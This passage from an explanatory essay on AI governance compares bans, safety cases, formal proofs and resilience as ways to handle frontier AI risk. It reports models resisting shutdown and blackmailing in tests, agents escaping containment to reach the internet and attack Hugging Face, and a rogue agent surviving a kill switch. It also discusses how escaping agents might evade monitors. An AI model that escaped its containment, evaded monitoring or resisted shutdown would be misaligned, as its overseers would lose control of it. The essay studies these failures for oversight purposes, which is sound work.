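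Alfour also objects to where the burden of proof falls. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely this is. He thinks developers should therefore have to stop unless they can prove that their work won't kill everyone. When control relies on evaluation, developers can continue until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. He points out that AISI describes its tests as not comprehensive and doesn't aim to designate any system as safe, so a model can pass them all without anyone having claimed that it is safe.

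The burden of proof decides what happens to models whose tests are inconclusive. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Tests show that five of these are dangerous and that 60 other models are safe. The remaining 35 are in doubt, and five of them are dangerous. If outsiders must prove danger, developers release 95 models, including five dangerous ones. If developers must prove safety, they release only the 60. With the stakes used earlier, where a safe release gains 1 unit and a dangerous one loses 20, the first rule loses 10 units overall and the second gains 60. If a dangerous release lost only 2 units, the first rule would do better, gaining 80. Alfour would make developers prove safety, which fits his stakes because he is thinking of extinction. In practice, tests can rarely establish that a powerful model is safe, so his rule would stop nearly all frontier development, as he intends.

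Torchbearer Community's summary of Alfour's argument compares AI companies with drug and aircraft makers, which must demonstrate safety first. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, also points to drug regulation and argues that a government review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. The comparison supports Alfour's view of who should have to demonstrate safety, but it doesn't make testing less important, because drug makers do this with clinical trials. ControlAI itself cites evaluations, including experiments in which models resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail.

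One reader who replied to Alfour pointed out that relevant laws did exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, and thought evaluators had helped bring them about. Others argued that lawmakers find it hard to require tests that nobody knows how to run, and that if evaluators are already at work, a new law need only make companies cooperate with them. American drug makers didn't have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, when public outcry over a disaster led Congress to strengthen rules that had developed over decades. On this view, evaluators are making it easier to impose the burden of proof that Alfour wants.

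Some replies raised concerns about evaluators. One reader thought the essay overstated its case but added that telling people a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may make them complacent about later models. Another agreed that evaluators belong to the same social circle as people at the companies, and wanted some evaluators from outside it.

Some of Alfour's factual claims are now out of date. He believed that no model had ever been blocked, postponed or constrained before its release, but OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's training pause in August was also partly a response to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alfour also claimed that no rules exist, but the European Commission can now restrict or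 withdraw a model, and by May OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its practices matched California's law and the EU's code of practice. His narrower claim, that outside evaluators have never forced a company to do anything, has held up better, because OpenAI itself decided to hold back Astra and pause training after its own tests and incidents.

### What a ban has to measure

A ban removes the need to test the systems it prevents, but someone has to decide which systems it covers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance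 across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

To apply the definition, officials would need capability evaluations with good elicitation. They could run these only on an existing system, which is presumably why the department's duties include supervising the destruction of superintelligence as well as enforcing the ban. The exact wording would matter too. The sponsors' announcement, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds people across "most domains". A model that matched people in many fields but surpassed them in few might be legal under that wording but not under the other.

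The temporary pause is easier to apply. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that it would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens (the words or parts of words it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. An inspector could check the estimate against records of chips and electricity.

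But as training methods improve, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, then in three years a model trained at the limit would match one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations today. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need capability tests to know how far. Evaluation would also increase after the pause, because companies would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced model, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

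The bill is unlikely to pass. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) rated its chances as low in September, when Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. Democrats have since won both chambers, Landes reports, but the House and Senate versions were still in committee. For now, developers share models with the federal government before release under a voluntary process that Trump created in June, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

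Dario Amodei thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would instead block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He has also delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Enforcing those thresholds would depend on evaluation even more than a ban would, but another of his ideas would depend on it less. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The company would have to wait however good the test results were, which would give people time to find what the tests had missed. Critics quoted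 in that article want a full ban because they expect his plan to leave the most dangerous work untouched.

The same day, OpenAI proposed its own limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It argued that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. These limits would apply however well a model did on alignment tests, but somebody would still have to measure the model's ability. OpenAI favours perplexity for this, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

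### Safety cases

Developers can also bear the burden of proof for each project individually. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying a system, and treats a system as safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk.

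A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a training run is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. With invented figures, the argument might run as follows:

- **The agents can't reach the internet.** Other models made 5,000 attempts to break out, and all failed.
- **The monitor will notice an agent that does get out.** It caught 95 of 100 staged escapes.
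- **Staff can stop an escaped agent before it does serious harm.** They did so in every drill.

By the rule of three, the failed attempts imply a chance of escape below about 0.06% per attempt. If the monitor independently misses 5% of escapes, fewer than about 1 attempt in 33,000 should end in an unnoticed escape, though a run with a million attempts could still produce 30. The monitor's true miss rate could be higher than 5%, because an agent that can find a new way out may also be good at avoiding the monitor, and the staged escapes may have been unusually easy to spot.

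Critics can find these weaknesses because the developer has written down how the evidence is supposed to support the conclusion. Most of the evidence still comes from evaluation, but a missing or inconclusive test now counts against going ahead.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

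Two weeks earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI already wrote safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to meaningfully improve a model's capabilities. Presumably those documents fell short of the standard OpenAI was aiming for. On 20 September, between the two statements, a model in training exploited a network flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

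The September guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, though by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from training to internal use or release.

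Under the guidelines, a colleague also looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, can then veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. These rules would have helped in June 2026, when on-call staff let a test continue after agents had turned a package store into a message board. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas an independent regulator with the same power wouldn't have to worry about OpenAI falling behind Anthropic.

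### Proof and safer design

Mathematical proof could replace more of the testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is accurate.

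Suppose an AI system controls the drain valve of a water tank:

- **World model:** each hour, incoming water raises the level by at most 2 metres, and an open valve lowers it by 3.
- **Specification:** the level must never exceed 10 metres.
- **Verifier:** it confirms that the system keeps the valve open whenever the level is 8 metres or more, and works out what follows.

If the level starts below 8 metres, it can't reach 10 within an hour. If it is between 8 and 10, the open valve lowers it by at least 1 metre in the next hour. With hourly checks, the level therefore never exceeds 10 metres however long the system runs, which no number of trial runs could establish.

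Then a storm raises the level by 4 metres an hour and the tank overflows. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model was wrong about the weather, so somebody still needed to check it against measured rainfall. Even if the inflow stayed within the limit on each of 1,000 days, by the rule of three it could still exceed the limit on up to 0.3% of days, or about once a year. The specification may also leave something out. This one only requires the level to stay below 10 metres, so a controller could satisfy it by flooding the village downstream.

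An AI system that writes software or advises people would need a world model of computer networks and human reactions, and nobody knows how to write an accurate one. Developers can still prove narrower claims. *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough* (Somani, 2026) claims only that proofs can make certain failures impossible within a defined boundary. For instance, a developer might prove that the software around an agent never forwards its messages to the internet.

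Somani uses Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent people false debt notices, as an example of what testing misses. Officials had reviewed the system and used it on hundreds of thousands of cases without noticing a faulty assumption about averaging income over time. But a proof that the software averaged incomes correctly would also have left the fault in place, because the assumption itself was wrong. Finding the fault required someone to compare the averages with what people had actually earned.

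*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* would require such guarantees only above some threshold of risk or capability, so people would still have to measure systems to find out which had crossed it. The paper argues that guaranteed systems could plausibly remain competitive with systems that lack guarantees. That is easy to believe for a valve controller, but nobody has built a general-purpose assistant with such guarantees.

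Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has instead proposed a safer design called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own and take no actions. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

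People would need to know how accurate those estimates were. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, and agents take a million actions a day. Even with perfect estimates, up to 10 seriously harmful actions a day could get through on average. If the estimates were ten times too low, up to 100 could. Serious harms are rare, so people would have few cases to check the estimates against.

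The system would also have to remain non-agentic. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz predicts that people will turn AI tools into agents and remove the human from the loop, because competition rewards it. He was writing about OpenAI's plans to keep AI as a tool, but his objection applies here too. A short program could turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to achieve some goal and carrying out that action. Evaluators would then have to test the program and the AI together. Bengio's design would remove the danger of a model's own hidden goals, which evaluators find especially hard to detect, but only if training left the model without any.

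### Resilience outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think evaluators often mistakenly treat safety as a property of the model itself. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The email may be ordinary marketing or an attempt to steal passwords, depending on who sends it and where its link leads, and the model usually lacks that information. Training the model to refuse would frustrate honest users, while criminals could get the text elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers that block known scams.

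In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to more advanced AI. They expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People would then have time to use familiar safety measures, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning policies that limit the damage when something goes wrong and help people recover. They distrust attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

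Resilience also requires measurement. A bank has to know how many fraudulent payments get past its checks, and the people who can fix a weakness have to hear about incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep testing models too, mainly to learn early what attackers will soon be able to do. But they wouldn't need those tests to show that a model is safe in every setting.

The Hugging Face attack provides evidence for and against them. Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI had noticed that its agents were responsible, so in this case the victim's defences worked better than the developer's monitoring. On the other hand, the agents had first escaped from OpenAI's closed environment. If safety depends on the setting, a system that can leave its setting is a serious problem.

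The main argument against relying on resilience is that some harms leave no time to adapt. Suppose a malicious program spreads by itself and doubles the number of infected computers every hour, starting from one. Defenders will face about 4,000 infected machines if they need 12 hours to stop it, and nearly 17 million if they need 24. If AI helps attackers halve the doubling time, defenders have to stop the program in half the time to keep the damage the same.

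OpenAI has argued on both sides of this. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) recommended releasing weaker systems first and learning from experience, so that society would face fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. But the criteria for priority risks in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) included harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable", which people can't learn from and then put right. Under the same criteria, a risk must also be measurable, so a danger that nobody knew how to test for would not qualify as a priority.

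David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead who oversaw reports on 12 frontier launches, thinks the time for learning by trial and error has passed. He argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to copy the overlapping safeguards of nuclear plants and airports, because an irreversible loss of control would be much worse than any single meltdown. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such safeguards, and differ from Robinson mainly in expecting most mistakes to stay small enough to learn from.

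Defenders can react faster, but they still have to know when to react. OpenAI has built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. But in July its agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert reached staff, so stopping them faster after the alert would have made almost no difference. Shutdown controls can also fail, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a later incident in which an AI "kill switch" didn't stop a rogue agent.

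### What each approach requires people to know

| Approach | What people still have to find out | How soon | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause | Who could train a forbidden system, and where the limit should be | Before anyone finishes training one | If the limit is too loose, someone may build a dangerous system. If it is too strict, people lose the benefits of safe ones. |
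| Safety case | Whether each claim holds, and whether the argument leaves out a danger | Before each training run or release | The developer goes ahead with misplaced confidence. |
| Proof or non-agentic design | Whether the world model, specification or predictions match reality | Before anyone relies on the system, and again when its surroundings change | The system causes harm that its guarantee seemed to exclude. |
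| Resilience | What is going wrong, and whether defences can contain it | Before the damage spreads too far to repair | People recover from small failures and improve their defences, but a catastrophe may leave no second chance. |

A ban based on computing power requires the least knowledge of AI itself. It is harder to enforce than to design, because a government has to find hidden data centres and persuade other countries to join. A government can later raise a limit that it set too low, but it may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous system. That favours starting with a strict limit if the possible harm is catastrophic, although the delay could also do harm, for example by holding back a medical discovery.

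The approaches work at different stages, so people can combine them. A government could limit the largest training runs, require safety cases for those it permits, and insist on proofs for critical parts such as the software that isolates a model. None of these measures would recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. People would then have to rely on resilience, and testing what the model can do would help them decide which defences to build first.
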